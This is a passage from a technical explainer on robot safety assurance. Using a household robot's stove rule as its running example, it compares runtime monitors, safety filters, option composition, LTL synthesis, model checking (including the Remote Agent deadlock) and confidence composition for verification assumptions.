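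This filter can't enforce the stove rule by itself, because the distance to the doorway is the same on both evenings. An engineer can solve this by connecting the filter to the monitor automaton. The filter then treats the doorway as a wall when the automaton is in On and lets the robot pass when the automaton is in Off.

*HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) puts such filters inside the skills of a hierarchical controller for several vehicles. Each vehicle's upper level chooses a skill, and the lower level executes it within the barrier constraints. A skill ends when it is complete or its time runs out. The constraints also apply to the next skill, so protection against collisions continues after a timeout.

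Ahmad and colleagues prove that their method is safe if the constraints hold when they first apply and the filter can satisfy them at every later step. A new constraint may arrive too late for the filter to keep satisfying it. For example, if someone lights the stove when the robot is 10 cm from the doorway and moving at 1 m/s, no permitted command can stop it in time. They report success and safety rates of at least 95% in simulated traffic. In the remaining cases, the proof's assumptions may not always have held, or some vehicles may have obeyed every constraint but failed to arrive.

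### Which rules an intervention can enforce

Research on computer security has worked out which rules a monitor can enforce with different kinds of intervention. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyses monitors that watch a program and can halt it. According to Basin's (2012) summary, such monitors can enforce only safety properties. The monitor has to halt the program just before a violation, but there is no such moment for a rule like "switch the stove off eventually", because the program could always still comply later.

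*Edit Automata* (Walker, Bauer and Ligatti, 2003) studies monitors that can also suppress individual actions or insert new ones. These monitors can enforce some rules that are not safety properties, by holding actions back until the whole sequence is acceptable. For example, if a program must record every payment it makes, the monitor can hold a payment in memory until the program also requests the record, and then carry out both. If the program never requests the record, the payment never happens.

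A robot's monitor can rarely do this. To make sure that every stove_on has a matching stove_off, it would have to hold back stove_on until the planner requested stove_off, then run one straight after the other, so nothing would get cooked. The planner might also wait for the water to boil before requesting stove_off, and the water cannot boil while the monitor is holding back stove_on. The monitor also cannot undo the effects of a physical action, such as burnt food, the way a database can cancel an unfinished transaction.

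The monitor also can't control everything that happens. Basin and colleagues distinguished actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) extended this distinction to several levels of control over each action. In the kitchen, the monitor's control varies from one event to the next.

| Event | Can the monitor prevent it? | Can the monitor bring it about? |
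|---|---|---|
| stove_on starts | Yes, by refusing the request | Yes |
| The robot leaves the kitchen | Yes, if there is still room to stop | Yes |
| stove_off completes | Yes, by refusing or interrupting it | Only by starting stove_off, which may fail |
| A person lights the burner | No | No |
| Ten minutes pass | No | No |

The monitor can enforce the strict stove rule by keeping the robot in the kitchen. It can't delay the deadline, so it can enforce the deadline rule only if stove_off succeeds in time. A rule that the burner must never be on in an empty kitchen is even harder to enforce, because a person could light the burner and leave while the robot is on the porch. The monitor can then send the robot back, but it can't prevent the violation.

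### Choosing interventions that leave the robot useful

A monitor that never lets the robot light the stove would keep the robot's own actions within all these rules, but the robot couldn't cook dinner. SMOF, a safety monitoring framework also from LAAS, helps engineers avoid such solutions. The engineer describes the dangerous states, adds a band of warning states around them, and lists the available interventions with their effects. A program then searches for a set of interventions that never lets the robot reach a dangerous state but still lets it reach the states it needs for its work.

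For the frying oil, the dangerous states might be those above 200°C and the warning states those between 180°C and 200°C. Preventing the robot from turning the burner up may not be enough, because the oil can keep heating at the current setting. Turning the burner down when the oil reaches 180°C could keep it below 200°C and still let the robot fry. Never lighting the burner would also be safe but would fail the second requirement. The answer is reliable only if the interventions are described accurately. If the oil heats faster than the model predicts, turning the burner down at 180°C may be too late.

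Sometimes no combination of the available interventions meets both requirements, as when the stove and smoke-alarm rules conflict. The engineer can then give the monitor another way to act instead of relaxing a rule. For example, a remote shut-off valve on the gas pipe would let the monitor put out the flame as soon as the alarm sounds, and the robot could leave once a sensor confirmed that the burner was off. The valve would also work if the robot were already on the porch or had dropped its gripper.

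## What can be guaranteed before deployment

Every intervention depends on the robot having enough time left, a working brake or a safe exit. Engineers would rather know before the robot enters the home that its planner and options will keep to the stove rule. A design-time guarantee is a proof of this, or a bound on its probability, established before deployment under stated assumptions. GARV's certificate is a narrow example because it covers one plan on one map. Other methods try to cover every sequence the planner may choose.

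### Options that fit together

In *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors* (1999), Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek showed how to chain robot controllers. Their robot arm kept a ball in the air with a paddle and had to guide it past an obstacle. Each controller worked only from certain positions and speeds of the ball, but from any of those it brought the ball to a known goal. One controller could therefore hand over to a second if the first one's goal was among the states the second could handle. Of the controllers that could handle the ball's current state, the robot always ran the one nearest the end of the chain. If a knock sent the ball off course, an earlier controller took over.

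The same condition applies to options. If $F_i$ is the set of states in which option $i$ may end and $I_{i+1}$ is the start set of the next option, the two fit together when

$$F_i\subseteq I_{i+1}.$$

To express the stove rule this way, an engineer can include the monitor's state in both sets.

| Option | May start when | Ends with |
|---|---|---|
| stove_on | The robot is in the kitchen | Robot in kitchen, monitor in On |
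| stove_off | The robot is in the kitchen | Robot in kitchen, monitor in Off |
| goto(porch) | The monitor is in Off | Robot on porch, monitor in Off |
| goto(kitchen) | The monitor is in Off | Robot in kitchen, monitor in Off |
| fetch(parcel) | The monitor is in Off | Parcel in gripper, monitor in Off |

The sequence stove_on, goto(porch) fails the test, because stove_on ends in On and goto(porch) may start only in Off. Adding stove_off between them makes the sequence pass, because each option then ends where the next may start. If the planner requests only options that pass this test, no sequence it chooses can break the rule, as long as every option behaves as listed. The engineer has to check 25 pairs of options instead of nearly ten million sequences of ten options.

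### Multiplying the bounds

Learned options don't always behave as listed. Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, therefore attach a probability to each one. Their options have a start set, a set of required end states and a time limit. Option $i$ meets its specification if, from every state in its start set, it reaches a required end state in time with probability at least $p_i$. They prove that if all the options meet their specifications, a sequence of $n$ of them succeeds with probability

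$$P(\text{all succeed})\;\ge\;\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i.$$

The theorem also covers planners that choose the next option according to the situation.

For a safety rule, an option must count as successful only if it obeys the rule throughout and ends in the next option's start set. Suppose each of five options succeeds with probability at least 0.99 from every state in its start set. If the first succeeds, the second begins in its own start set, so it also succeeds with probability at least 0.99. The same holds for each later option, so all five succeed with probability at least $0.99^5 \approx 0.951$.

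This calculation is valid even if the options don't fail independently, provided each bound holds from the worst permitted start. If steam on the camera lens makes every option less reliable, either the start sets must exclude a steamed-up lens or the bounds must hold with one.

The bound weakens quickly as jobs get longer. For a sequence as long as Figure AI's 61-action dishwasher demonstration, a bound of 0.99 on each option guarantees only a 54% chance of success. Guaranteeing 95% would require a bound of about 0.9992 on each option, or fewer than one failure in a thousand runs.

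### When an option ends in the wrong place

Suppose the second of the five options stays safe as often as before, but in 20% of its runs it ends outside the third option's start set. For example, goto(kitchen) might stop too far from the stove for the robot to reach the knob. The engineer doesn't know how stove_off behaves from there, so those runs have to count as failures. This lowers the second option's bound from 0.99 to 0.79 and the sequence's bound to $0.99^4\times0.79=0.76$. If goto(kitchen) always stops too far away, the bound is zero, even though every option still passes its own test.

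This happens easily with learned options. Meehan, Rademacher and colleagues (2024), in *Composing Option Sequences by Adaptation*, trained five options for a simulated robot arm: reach for a cup, grasp it, lift it, carry it and place it. They defined each option's end set to be exactly the next option's start set, but trained the options separately. Sequences of four or five options succeeded less than 5% of the time. Grasp followed by lift was the only pair to succeed in more than half of its runs, and reach followed by grasp never succeeded.

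The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the sets of states as defined and the states that occurred. The reach option ended with the gripper in positions that satisfied its definition, but the grasp option had not been trained from those positions. They argue that two options can work together only if the states where the first one actually ends are among those from which the second was trained. Retraining each option from the states where the previous one stopped worked best for the full sequence. The researchers measured whether the arm placed the cup, so the experiment doesn't show how often such a mismatch causes harm.

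These failures don't contradict Neary and colleagues' theorem, because the grasp option could not have met a high bound from every state in its stated start set. An engineer who tested the option from that whole set, not just from the states used in training, would have found the problem before combining the options.

### What Neary and colleagues verified

In the tests, an agent had to reach a goal in a simulated labyrinth with probability at least 0.95, without touching the lava in some of the rooms. Twelve options each covered a part of the labyrinth. A program worked out how reliable each option had to be, trained the one furthest below its target, estimated that option's success rate and then revised the targets.

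In the grid version, each movement had a 10% chance of going wrong. The program first chose the shortest route, which led through the lava rooms, and required the option for one of them to succeed 97% of the time. After 500,000 training steps, that option had reached only 88%. The program then switched to a longer route without lava, made up of five options with a target of 99% each, and trained them until the whole system succeeded more than 95% of the time.

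Two other versions gave similar results. In one, the agent saw only a small image of its surroundings. Its lava-room option reached a success rate of 94%, which would have given the whole route 91%, so the program again chose the safer way round. In the other, the agent rolled a ball through the labyrinth in a physics simulator.

The researchers also arranged six rooms into four different labyrinths. By the fourth, the program could build a route entirely from options it had already trained. Before the agent took a step there, the program predicted that the route would meet the 0.95 target. A household robot could benefit in the same way if its options worked equally well in a new sequence or a new home.

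"Verified" has a limited meaning here, because the success rates are estimated from test runs. For the grid, the researchers ran each option 300 times from randomly chosen starts. Even if all 300 runs succeeded, they would give only 95% confidence that the option's success rate is at least 99%. With five such options, the confidence that all five rates are at least 99% could be as low as 75%.

Testing from random starts also gives an average success rate, while the theorem requires the worst-case rate. If an option succeeds every time from one start and 90% of the time from another, its average is 95%. But if the previous option always leaves the robot at the worse start, the true rate is 90%. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are rough, especially for the rolling ball, which has infinitely many possible starts. In the grid, however, the predicted success rate of the whole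 system closely matched the measured one.

The lava was forbidden whatever the agent had done before, so none of these tasks had a rule like the stove rule. The theory covers such rules if the engineer adds the state of an automaton to the state of the world, but the experiments did not test this.

### Building the planner from the rule

Instead of checking sequences that a planner might choose, engineers can have a program construct a planner that obeys the rule. This is called synthesis. It starts from a model of the world, which lists the possible states and the result of each action. Tumova and colleagues describe the basic procedure for LTL:

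1. Translate the formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads infinite traces. It accepts a trace if it can pass through certain marked states again and again.
2. Combine this automaton with the model, so that each combined state records both the state of the world and the state of the automaton.
3. Search the combined states for a path that leads to a loop containing a marked state.
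4. Read off the actions along the path and the loop. The robot carries out the path once and then repeats the loop.

Suppose the robot must repeatedly cook and visit the porch while obeying the stove rule. The search can't use a step from "kitchen, stove on" to "porch, stove on", because no continuation would satisfy the formula. It can return the loop stove_on, stove_off, goto(porch), goto(kitchen). A robot following this loop will never leave a lit stove, as long as the real actions have the results listed in the model.

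If the search finds no loop, no plan in the model can satisfy the formula. The engineer then knows before deployment that either the rules conflict, the robot lacks a necessary ability, or the model is too pessimistic. Tumova and colleagues mention methods that revise the rules, add assumptions or give the robot new skills until a plan exists.

This basic procedure assumes that every action has one known result. If stove_off may fail, a fixed list of actions is no longer enough, and the program has to choose each action based on what has happened so far. Synthesis can solve this as a game against the environment, as when a shield is computed from a model, but it produces the planner itself rather than a filter on another planner's choices.

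Some synthesis methods make the assumptions part of the formula, as

$$\varphi_{\text{assumptions}}\rightarrow\varphi_{\text{goal}}.$$

A specification can include an assumption about the environment, as in "if every stove_off puts out the flame, the robot never leaves a lit burner". The assumption makes the specification easier to satisfy, but the whole formula is true whenever the assumption is false. If the valve sticks and the robot walks away from the lit burner, it has still satisfied its specification. A monitor can check for such broken assumptions while the robot works.

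### Training options with a safety automaton

*The Logical Options Framework* (Araki, Li and colleagues, 2021) combines this kind of planning with learned options. An engineer splits the specification into a task, such as delivering one package and then another, and a safety rule, such as never hitting an obstacle. The robot learns one option for each subgoal of the task. A planning algorithm then uses the task's automaton to find the best order for running them. For a new task with the same subgoals, the robot can keep its options and recompute only the order.

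In the general version, the options train in a combination of the world and a safety automaton. Each policy receives the states of both the robot and the automaton, and breaking the rule reduces the reward. An option trained this way can behave differently depending on whether the automaton is in On or Off, even though the option has no memory of what happened before it started.

The main theorem states that the resulting planner completes the task and earns as much reward on average as the best possible policy. It has several conditions:

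- From every stage of the task, the robot can finish by reaching subgoals, without needing an outside event such as a phone call.
- Each subgoal corresponds to a single state of the world, and the robot can reach any state from any other.
- Every step costs some reward, but never an infinite amount, and an episode ends only when the robot reaches its goal.
- The learned options and the order of options are optimal.

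The third condition encourages the robot to finish the task, because a robot that never finishes loses reward forever. But the guarantee covers only finishing the task. Araki and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot can't finish without breaking the safety rule, the best policy is to break it, because doing so carries only a finite penalty.

The robot may also break the rule when a safe way exists. Suppose it loses one point for each step and 20 points for leaving a stove lit, and going back to switch the stove off takes 30 steps. The robot loses ten fewer points by leaving it on. The penalty therefore has to exceed the points lost on the longest safe detour the robot may need.

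Araki and colleagues suggest ending the training episode at a violation if safety should come before the task. This isn't enough by itself when the robot loses reward at every step, because it could break the rule to avoid further losses. Neary and colleagues guarded against this in their rolling-ball labyrinth by adding a penalty for touching the lava, so that the agent would not learn to touch it on purpose to end the episode early.

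### Why the stove rule is a difficult case

Since the options train independently of the task, the safety rule in this framework can't change when the robot reaches a new subgoal. The stove rule, however, changes at two subgoals of any cooking task. Completing stove_on closes the kitchen doorway to the robot, and completing stove_off reopens it.

In Araki and colleagues' workaround, the engineer gives each subgoal in the safety rule a duplicate label that the safety automaton can use. Every option then trains in every state of that automaton, including states the robot would normally reach only late in a task. The planner passes the automaton's current state to each new option it starts.

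For the stove, goto(porch) would train in both the Off and On states. Its expected reward from On would include the penalty for leaving, so if the penalty were high enough, a planner that compares total rewards would run stove_off first. This would require more training, since each option would need to learn what to do in every state of an automaton that merges the rules for all the appliances.

The experiments did not test this version. Araki and colleagues simulated a delivery task on a grid, a two-jointed arm that touched coloured balls, and an arm that packed food into a lunchbox. The tasks included fixed sequences, choices between subgoals and deliveries that someone might cancel. The framework needed only 10 to 50 planning updates to adapt its options to a new task. But only the delivery grid contained obstacles, and the safety rule there was a fixed penalty for hitting one. The results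 show that the options are easy to reuse, but they do not show how well the robot would obey a rule that depends on its earlier actions.

The guarantee of optimal reward requires each subgoal to be a single state, a condition that can fail outside a grid. In the two arm tasks, the subgoals were small regions, so the guarantee did not apply. A competing method that learned a separate policy for each stage of the task trained much more slowly but eventually earned more reward.

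### Lower variability without a guarantee

Some methods with "safe" in their name don't try to prove that a robot obeys a rule. Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2018), in *Safe Option-Critic*, train options to avoid situations with unpredictable rewards. They use the temporal-difference error $\delta$, the gap between the reward the agent expected and its updated estimate after a step. Training maximises

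$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q(s_0,o_0)-\psi\,\delta^2\bigr],$$

where $Q(s_0,o_0)$ is the expected total reward from the first state and option, and $\psi$ sets how strongly the agent avoids surprises.

On a grid of four rooms, one patch of floor was slippery. Stepping on it gave a random reward between −15 and 15, with the same average as ordinary floor. Agents trained only for reward took the shortest route across the patch, while those trained with the extra term went around it. In three Atari games, the best setting of $\psi$ also raised the average score, for example from 2,285 to 2,711 in Ms. Pac-Man. But too high a value made the agent too cautious. In Q*bert, the score fell from 16,881 without the extra term to 298 with $\psi=0.25$.

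A penalty on unpredictable reward is a poor substitute for the stove rule. If a robot leaves a burner lit every evening but earns the same reward for the parcel each time, its reward is predictable, so the penalty would give it no reason to change until a fire altered the reward. Jain and colleagues prove how to calculate the training updates, but they don't prove any limit on how often the agent enters a dangerous state.

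### Large models, learned policies and changing homes

A guarantee for a real home needs a model with a great many states. Ten rooms and twenty on/off appliances already give about ten million combinations. Tracking which room one person is in raises that to about a hundred million, before the model includes pans, doors or the robot's arm. Synthesis then multiplies the total by the number of automaton states, which can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, according to Tumova and colleagues. If actions have uncertain results, some formulas need an automaton that can grow doubly exponentially, as a monitor can.

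Engineers can reduce the computation by allowing only simpler kinds of formula, planning a limited distance ahead or searching a sample of the states. Faster searches often give weaker guarantees of finding a plan when one exists. The problem is harder still if the robot can't observe the full state, which is normal because, for example, it may be facing away from the stove.

Learned policies pose a different problem because nobody can tell from millions of network weights what stove_off will do in every kitchen. Testing can supply the probabilities, but high bounds need many runs. An engineer would need roughly 3,700 runs without a failure to support a bound of 0.9992 for one option with 95% confidence. Retraining the option would make those results out of date.

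The model of the world can also be wrong from the start or become wrong later, as when a new doorway invalidates a GARV certificate. Tumova and colleagues point out that the robot's abilities and task may change after the planner is finished. For example, the gripper might wear until it slips on the knob.

Tumova and two co-workers calculated the strongest disturbance under which an underwater vehicle could still meet its specification, so they did not have to guess how strong the currents would be. The vehicle's operators can compare that limit with the conditions on the day. An engineer could do something similar for the stove by calculating how often stove_off may fail before the robot misses its safety target. Verhagen and Tumova planned how free-floating robots could push objects around a space station. On a laboratory test platform, their simplified collision model was not accurate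 enough for the robots to follow the original plan, so the robots had to replan as they went.

### The Remote Agent deadlock

In a NASA experiment, a careful check missed an error in a part of the software that it didn't cover. The software, Remote Agent, planned and carried out activities on the Deep Space 1 spacecraft without step-by-step commands from Earth. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues (2000) describe its verification in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*.

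Early in development, a team used model checking, in which a program searches every possible behaviour of a model for violations. The team manually translated part of the executive, the component that carried out plans, from Lisp code into a model. The model checker found five errors in how parallel processes interacted, and the developers acknowledged that testing would not have found them.

In May 1999, Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft and then stopped partway through its plan because two processes were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal from the other. According to the Remote Agent team, the same race between them had occurred thousands of times on ground computers without causing a deadlock.

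The cause was a gap between two steps that should have run as one. A process checked whether anything had changed and, if nothing had, went to sleep until the next signal. If the signal arrived between the check and the sleep, the process missed it and could wait forever. Before the flight, the model checker had found an error of the same form in a different part of the executive, but the model did not include the part that failed.

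After the deadlock, a second team used model checking on the flight software and quickly found the error. Model checking could therefore have caught it before launch if someone had applied it to that part of the program. During the flight, ground controllers first noticed trouble when Remote Agent failed to switch off the spacecraft's engine on time.

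## How runtime monitors and design-time guarantees compare and combine

A runtime monitor for Remote Agent could have checked a simple rule, such as "the engine switches off within a minute of its scheduled time". It would have raised an alarm whatever caused the delay, including a deadlock in code that nobody had modelled. But the alarm would have come in mid-flight, with the engine still running, rather than before launch.

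| | Runtime monitor | Design-time guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviours covered | The run in progress | Every run that the model allows |
| Main assumptions | Events are accurate and arrive in time, and the intervention works | The model includes everything that can happen |
| When an error comes to light | During the run | Before deployment |
| Cost before operation | Writing the rule, fitting and testing sensors | Building the model and completing the proof |
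| Cost during operation | Computing time, false alarms, interrupted tasks | None until something changes |
| Learned components | The monitor needs only their events | The proof needs a bound on their behaviour |
| New surroundings | The monitor works if its events still mean the same | The model, and often the proof, needs revision |
| What remains unprotected | Hazards without a rule, late or wrong events | Hazards without a rule, anything outside the model |

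Suppose that over 365 monitored evenings, the planner never issues a request to leave a lit stove. It could still do so on nearly 1% of future evenings, while a proof that it never does would cover all of them. But the proof assumes that stove_off puts out the flame, so it doesn't apply if the valve sticks. A monitor with a flame sensor would detect the stuck valve unless the sensor were also broken.

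If a programming mistake would send the robot to the porch too early, a model checker finds it while the programmer can still correct it. A monitor blocks the walk each time but leaves the mistake in place, so the parcel may never arrive. The monitor is much easier to build, because it has three states while a model of the home has millions, but the household later has to put up with false alarms and interrupted dinners.

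An engineer who retrains stove_off can keep the same monitor but must retest the option to restore its bound. Both methods can fail in a new home. If the home has a second hob that produces no events, the monitor will not detect a flame there, and the old proof does not cover it. RoboGuard can rewrite its rules for a new map, but it guarantees only that plans obey the rewritten formula. Neither a monitor nor a design-time guarantee helps with the tea towel on the burner unless someone has thought of a rule for it.

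### Monitoring moves the proof to other components

Runtime assurance seems to let engineers avoid verifying the main controller. With SOTER, for example, they can replace that controller without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues point out that checking the safety mechanism gets no harder as the controller grows more complex. This is an advantage for a robot whose planner changes every few months.

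Engineers still have to show that the monitor detects danger in time, that the switching logic hands over control correctly and that the fallback controller keeps the robot safe. In aviation, the standard is that the worst failures should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. Engineers therefore can't rely on testing alone and need a component simple enough to analyse.

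The stove monitor is simple enough, but its fallback may not be. To "go back and run stove_off", the robot must find the knob, grasp it and turn it, probably with the same kind of learned policy that nobody could verify in the main controller. A remote gas valve would be far easier to verify, but the safe action in a home often takes skill, which is a serious obstacle to copying the aircraft design there.

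The fallback controller doesn't always have to be verified in advance. Hobbs and colleagues describe systems that calculate a safe path during operation and keep the latest one in case they can't find another. The safety proof then depends on that calculation and the model it uses.

They also warn that runtime assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller. For example, if the monitor and fallback fail in 1% of emergencies, a main controller that causes one emergency a week will lead to an accident about every two years, compared with about once a century if it causes one emergency a year.

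A safety mechanism can itself cause harm. If a navigation sensor failed, the F-16's recovery system could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it towards the ground. Its designers added checks for missing signals and unreasonable readings, and ranked "do no harm" above preventing collisions.

### The monitor has to finish on time

A monitor's verdict must be correct and arrive in time to be useful. In *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, de Niza, Andersson and Moreno handle these two requirements with small components called enforcers. A logical enforcer replaces unsafe commands, and a temporal enforcer issues a safe default command if the normal one isn't ready.

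Engineers can check in advance whether a set of regularly repeated programs will finish on time. Suppose program $i$ needs at most $C_i$ milliseconds of processor time every $T_i$ milliseconds, and programs with shorter periods have priority. All of them meet their deadlines if

$$\sum_i \frac{C_i}{T_i}\le \ln 2\approx 0.69.$$

For example, a robot's motor controller might need 2 milliseconds of processor time in every 10, its monitor 10 in every 50, and its planner's message handler 40 in every 200. These fractions add up to 0.6, so the condition holds. If a fault makes the monitor need 35 milliseconds in every 50, the sum rises to 1.1, which is more than the processor can supply. The message handler, which has the lowest priority, will then run late.

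The operating system can prevent this by pausing any program that uses up its time budget. That protects the other programs but still leaves the robot without a verdict. The temporal enforcer therefore reserves the last part of the budget for a short, verified routine that returns a default verdict, which could be "refuse" for a request to leave the kitchen. If the full verdict arrives later, the monitor should repeat the check before using it, because someone may have lit the burner in the meantime.

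de Niza and colleagues tested both enforcers on a small indoor drone that a person steered with a game controller. The logical enforcer had to keep the drone inside a virtual fence, and it evaluated its formulas with Z3, a general-purpose logic solver. The researchers sped up the solver but never obtained a guaranteed maximum running time. When it took too long, the temporal enforcer made the drone hover, which kept it inside the fence. They give no number of flights or interventions, so the test doesn't show how reliable the arrangement is. It does show that the safety check itself can be the part that runs late.

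### When an assumption fails

The opposite claim is that a proof is worthless once its assumptions fail. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) accept the basic point in *ModelPlex*, writing that if the real system departs from the model, "all bets are off".

A robot can lose its guarantee without putting anyone in danger. Suppose the proof assumes that stove_off takes at most fifteen seconds, but it takes twenty. If the robot waits by the stove until the flame is out, nobody is at risk. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues make this distinction for an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, and propose working out when each assumption matters.

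For example, the vehicle's proof assumes that its obstacle detector never misses an obstacle and never reports one that isn't there. Only a false report matters when the detector currently reports an obstacle, and only a missed obstacle matters when it reports none. (The paper's formula swaps these two cases, although the explanation beside it is correct.) An alarm for every broken assumption would therefore stop the vehicle more often than necessary.

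A proof also gives the engineer a list of conditions to monitor. Fisher, Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Increasing Confidence in Autonomous Systems*, describe generating monitors from the assumptions used in model checking. When one of these monitors raises an alarm, the program that controls the robot can take into account that the guarantee may no longer apply. For the stove, such a monitor could check

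$$G\bigl(\textit{stove\_off starts}\rightarrow F_{[0,\,15\text{ s}]}\,\textit{flame out}\bigr).$$

### Model-checking the program and monitoring the motion

Desai, Dreossi and Seshia (2017), in *Combining Model Checking and Runtime Verification for Safe Robotics*, divide a drone's software at the boundary between planning and motion. Their framework, Drona, works in four steps:

1. Programmers write the high-level software in P, a language in which state machines communicate by sending events.
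2. A model checker runs this software through many possible orders of events. It replaces the physical drone with a simple assumption: each goto command keeps the drone inside a tube around the straight path and reaches the target in time.
3. The researchers learn how wide the tube should be, and how long the flight should take, from recorded flights.
4. During each mission, a monitor compares the drone's position with the assumption and warns when the margin shrinks.

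In signal temporal logic, the assumption for one goto command is

$$(d_{\text{path}}<\varepsilon)\;U_{[0,t]}\;(d_{\text{goal}}<\varepsilon).$$

Here $d_{\text{path}}$ is the drone's distance from the straight line, $d_{\text{goal}}$ is its distance from the target, $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error and $t$ is the time limit. The planner chooses paths whose tube is clear of obstacles. If the monitor detects that the drone has left the tube, the argument that it will avoid obstacles no longer holds, even if it hasn't hit anything.

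$\varepsilon$ and $t$ depend on the distance and direction of the flight. The researchers fitted them by linear regression to more than 1,000 simulated flights. For a level ten-metre flight along one axis of the map, their formula gives an error of about 1.7 metres, assuming its distances are in metres.

The test case was a surveillance drone in simulation, running real flight-control software. The high-level program had about 3,500 lines. Within minutes, the model checker found that the drone could take off with a low battery. Ordinary simulation had missed this because the simulated drone always started fully charged. Several more hours of simulation found no new mistakes in the P program, only some where it connected to code in another language.

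The learned limits did less well as a guarantee. The drone broke the assumption on two of 50 flights around a tilted figure of eight, so the true rate could be as high as about 14%. Some violations are to be expected, because ordinary regression estimates the typical error, not the largest possible one. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that the limits are not strict bounds and use the monitor to catch the exceptions. In other simulated flights, it detected the drone straying from its planned path and coming within half a metre of an obstacle.

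The model checking may not be exhaustive either, which is why the researchers also call it systematic testing. It is good at finding mistakes but doesn't prove that none remain.

A household version could check the planner's program against the stove rule while assuming that goto(table) stays in the kitchen and stove_off puts out the flame. The robot would monitor both assumptions. If it took a shortcut to the table through the hall, its distance from the expected path would grow before it reached the doorway, giving it time to stop.

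### Deriving the monitor from the proof

Engineers who write assumptions by hand can leave one out. Mitsch and Platzer's method, ModelPlex, instead derives the runtime check from the model used in the proof. Their example is a water tank that must not overflow, and it applies equally well to a robot filling a sink.

The model contains the water level $x$, the maximum level $m$ and the flow $f$, which is positive when the sink fills and negative when it drains. The controller chooses a new flow at least once every $\varepsilon$ seconds. To prevent an overflow before the next decision, the model permits only

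$$-1\le f\le\frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}.$$

A theorem prover can show that a sink which starts within its limits will stay within them under this rule. ModelPlex then converts the model into a condition on two successive measurements. Writing $x^+$ for the new level after $t$ seconds, the condition amounts to

$$-1\le f\le\frac{m-x}{\varepsilon},\qquad x^+=x+ft,\qquad x^+\ge0,\qquad 0\le t\le\varepsilon.$$

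If the measurements satisfy the condition, the model could have produced the same change, so the proof covers it. Suppose the sink can hold 10 litres and contains 9.5, and the controller sets the flow once per second. It may choose a flow of up to 0.5 litres per second. If it commands 0.8, the monitor rejects the command before any water flows, and a fallback closes the tap. If it commands 0.5 but the level reaches 10.2 litres a second later, the monitor detects that the water isn't behaving as the model predicts, perhaps because someone emptied a jug into the sink.

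The monitor can reject a bad command in advance, but it can detect unexpected physical behaviour only after it has begun, when the sink may already have overflowed. Mitsch and Platzer guarantee a safe fallback only if the real system can't depart from the model by more than a known amount. Without such a limit, the fallback starts as early as possible but may still be too late.

Readings from real sensors would also violate the exact equation $x^+=x+ft$ almost every time, because no reading is perfect. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose state the sensors don't fully reveal. The derived condition is still a formula about real numbers, which a computer can't always evaluate exactly. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* therefore treats the step from formula to running code as needing its own verification.

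ModelPlex compares only two states at a time, so for the stove rule the engineer has to include the monitor automaton's state, Off or On, in the model. Otherwise the step through the doorway looks the same on evenings A and B.

### From confidence in the assumptions to confidence in the guarantee

Some assumptions can't be checked with certainty. For example, a robot can't measure the true distance to an obstacle independently of its sensors. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) therefore estimates the probability that each assumption holds and combines the estimates.

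First, they verify the system and write down a logical formula over assumptions that is sufficient for safety. Next, they build a monitor for each assumption and calibrate it on recorded runs. A monitor $M$ is well calibrated for assumption $A$ if the assumption holds in about 80% of the cases where $M$ reports 0.8. Its average error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|P(A\mid M)-M\bigr|.$$

The final step is to combine the monitors according to the formula. If safety needs both of two assumptions, the simplest method multiplies their probabilities. With 0.95 confidence that stove_off worked and 0.90 that the robot's position estimate is correct, the result is 0.855. If either of two flame sensors is enough and each is 90% likely to be working, the result is $1-0.1^2=0.99$, assuming the sensors fail independently. If steam would blind both at once, the second sensor adds nothing and the confidence should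 stay at 0.90.

Ruchkin and colleagues prove that the combined figure differs from the true probability of safety by at most $e_1+e_2+e_3$ on average. Here $e_3$ is the combined monitor's calibration error, while $e_1$ and $e_2$ limit how often the system stays safe even though its behaviour falls outside the model or the assumptions. If a household robot often stays safe with a broken assumption, as when stove_off is merely slow, the bound becomes too loose to be useful, and the figure would usually be too low.

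The method was tested in two simulations. In 2,002 runs, a car with a weak engine had to climb a hill within 110 steps, and some of the hills were steeper than the verified model assumed. In 194 runs, an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, with a 33% chance that a fin would jam. In each system, one monitor checked the starting or current state, and another checked whether the system moved as the model predicted.

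The table gives two measures for each method. "Ranking" is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen safe case above an unsafe one, so guessing would give 0.5. "Error" is the average gap between the reported confidence and the actual frequency of safe outcomes.

| Monitor | Car: ranking | Car: error | Vehicle: ranking | Vehicle: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State only | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
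| Motion only | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Product of the two | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.14 |

Every combination ranked cases better than either monitor alone. The last two methods need recordings of both monitors running together. The product lets engineers develop each monitor separately, so it is probably the most practical choice for a robot with parts from several suppliers.

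None of these figures would justify letting a robot decide by itself to leave a stove. In the worst confidence band, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points in both tests. Retuning the monitors to be more cautious removed this error for the underwater vehicle but hardly changed it for the car. The researchers found that one of the car's monitors had become less cautious when it reported 90% confidence or more, when an operator would be most likely to trust it. They suggest using the method as an early warning and not to make the final decision about safety.

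### What certification depends on

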